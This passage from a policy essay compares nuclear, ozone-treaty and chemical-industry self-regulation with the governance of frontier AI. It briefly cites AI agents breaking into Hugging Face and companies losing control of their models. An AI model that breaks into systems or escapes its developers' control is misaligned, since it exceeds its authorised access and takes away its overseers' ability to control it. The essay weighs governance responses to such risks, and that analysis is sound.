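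The trade ban worked because it made joining the treaty worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying out, but would lose $20 million a year if the whole world refused to trade with it. If the members make up 30 percent of the world market, staying out costs the country $6 million in lost trade, so it stays out. If they make up two-thirds, staying out costs about $13 million, so it joins. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, with a tipping point in this example at half the market. Barrett's earlier book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), develops the idea of a tipping point. The treaty also came into force only after countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to sign didn't have to give up CFCs alone.

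Poorer countries had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators of their own. The treaty gave them more time, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of complying. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty at first only halved the use of the main CFCs. Less than three years later, when the science was clearer and substitutes were on the way, its members agreed to phase them out completely. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the treaty has stopped 99 percent of world production of these chemicals.

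There has been some cheating. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman point to a recent rise in emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 from China. Scientists took years to notice the increase and trace its source, but they eventually succeeded because the gas drifted to measuring stations in other countries.

Barrett doesn't think negotiators can easily repeat the success of the Montreal Protocol. Ozone loss harmed every country, the substitutes were cheap compared with the skin cancer they prevented, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

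### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

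King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law required factories to file, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type, so that a large plant didn't look dirty just because it was large.

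The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier to begin with than others in the same lines of business. Over the decade, the industry's toic emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in several tests they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the program didn't speed up members' progress and weak evidence that it slowed them down.

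King and Lenox suggest that the program worked as a "smoke screen." When every member has the same label, outsiders can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so a company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining. They also contrast the chemical companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch because they need the fish stock to last. The companies were protecting their reputation, which they could do by cutting pollution or by improving their publicity.

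Economists later compared members' plants with closely matched plants of non-members and found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16 percent. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent. Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news, while neighbors bear most of the harm from a slow leak.

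The chemical industry later added outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and to a security program that third parties would verify. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs need impartial checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation. The nuclear industry's INPO had both impartial checks and outside pressure from early on.

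### How far these cases apply to AI

| | Nuclear operators | Ozone treaty | Responsible Care | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | 26 utilities (2010) | A few large producers, most of the world's states | 130 to 160 companies | About a dozen companies, two leading states |
| **Commercial rivalry** | Weak | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
| **How violations come to light** | Inspectors at fixed sites | Air samples and trade records | Emissions reports required by law | Access to a company's computers and records |
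| **Safer substitute** | The same electricity from a better-run plant | New refrigerants | Cleaner processes | None for the most capable models |
| **Pace of change** | Decades | Years | Years | Months |
| **Military value** | Low | Low | Low | Potentially decisive |

INPO manages with more members than there are frontier AI developers, so the number of companies isn't the main obstacle. But AI companies have less to lose from a rival's accident than nuclear utilities do. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry stopped growing for three decades. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI companies disclosed more and tightened their safeguards, but investors were still willing to invest in OpenAI. AI companies also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. If each company had to pay part of the damage from any other's accident, it would have more reason to care how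 its rivals ran their tests.

Rivalry also makes inspection harder. When the oil spill commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO, it warned in *Changing Business as Usual* that they were more fragmented than the utilities, had more technical secrets to protect, and would worry about antitrust law. Secrecy and antitrust law are serious problems for AI companies too. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other operators, but OpenAI is unlikely to let a Google engineer spend two weeks with its research staff. Evaluators such as METR avoid this conflict because they don't sell models, but unlike INPO's inspectors, theirs can't take what they learn back to a rival developer.

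Researchers disagree about how much a voluntary body could achieve. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Oxford, draws on nuclear power and aviation to advise groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. It argues that voluntary programs can play an important role by using the companies' own expertise. Lawfare is more skeptical of the forum as it stands, because the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Peach Bottom supports both positions, since the industry's experts understood the plant's problems early but a regulator had to make the company fix them.

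RAND lists several possible models for AI security, including an industry consortium that certifies companies. Certification would have more effect if insurers or large customers refused to deal with uncertified companies, as the nuclear insurer threatens to do.

The White House accord resembles Responsible Care more than it resembles INPO. The accord and Responsible Care both list management practices without setting limits on harm, though the accord also calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first. Signatories could also use the accord as a smoke screen. King and Lenox could expose this problem in Responsible Care only because the law made members and non-members publish comparable figures every year. AI companies don't publish comparable figures on how often they lose control of their models, so nobody could yet study the accord the same way.

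DuPont's change of mind suggests looking for companies that would profit from a safety rule. For example, a developer that had spent heavily on preventing the theft of its models might want the government to require all developers to do the same. This approach is less promising for a limit on capability. A refrigerator works well with a different coolant, but no company has a safer product that does everything a more capable model would. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should build controllable, specialized tools instead of general and autonomous AI. Such tools could replace general models for some uses, but a customer who wants an agent to run a whole project would still want a general model.

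Any country could escape Montreal's trade ban by joining the treaty and giving up CFCs. American chip controls are a little like that ban, but China can't get Nvidia's best chips by adopting a safety standard, so the controls give it no reason to adopt one. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something closer to Montreal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries that regulate AI properly, and certified countries would refuse to buy AI products from the others or sell them chips. Certification would then give a country access to a large market and a supply of chips. The United States would first have to accept the standard itself, and Trump has rejected global rules.

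Slow institutions would also struggle with AI. If inspectors visited an AI company every two years, as INPO's teams visit a plant, they would miss several generations of models. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Its members showed that a weak first limit can become a strong one, as Amodei hopes his 14-day wait will. It helped that the chemistry stayed the same while they negotiated, whereas a fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve.

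AI differs from these earlier cases most in its military importance. No government expected CFCs to decide a war, so rich countries could persuade poor ones to give them up by paying for substitutes. A government that believes AI could decide a war will want far more than money before it accepts a limit, and much better proof that its rival is complying with the same limit. The nuclear and chemical cases are therefore a better guide to what American companies could do under American law than to what the United States and China could agree on.
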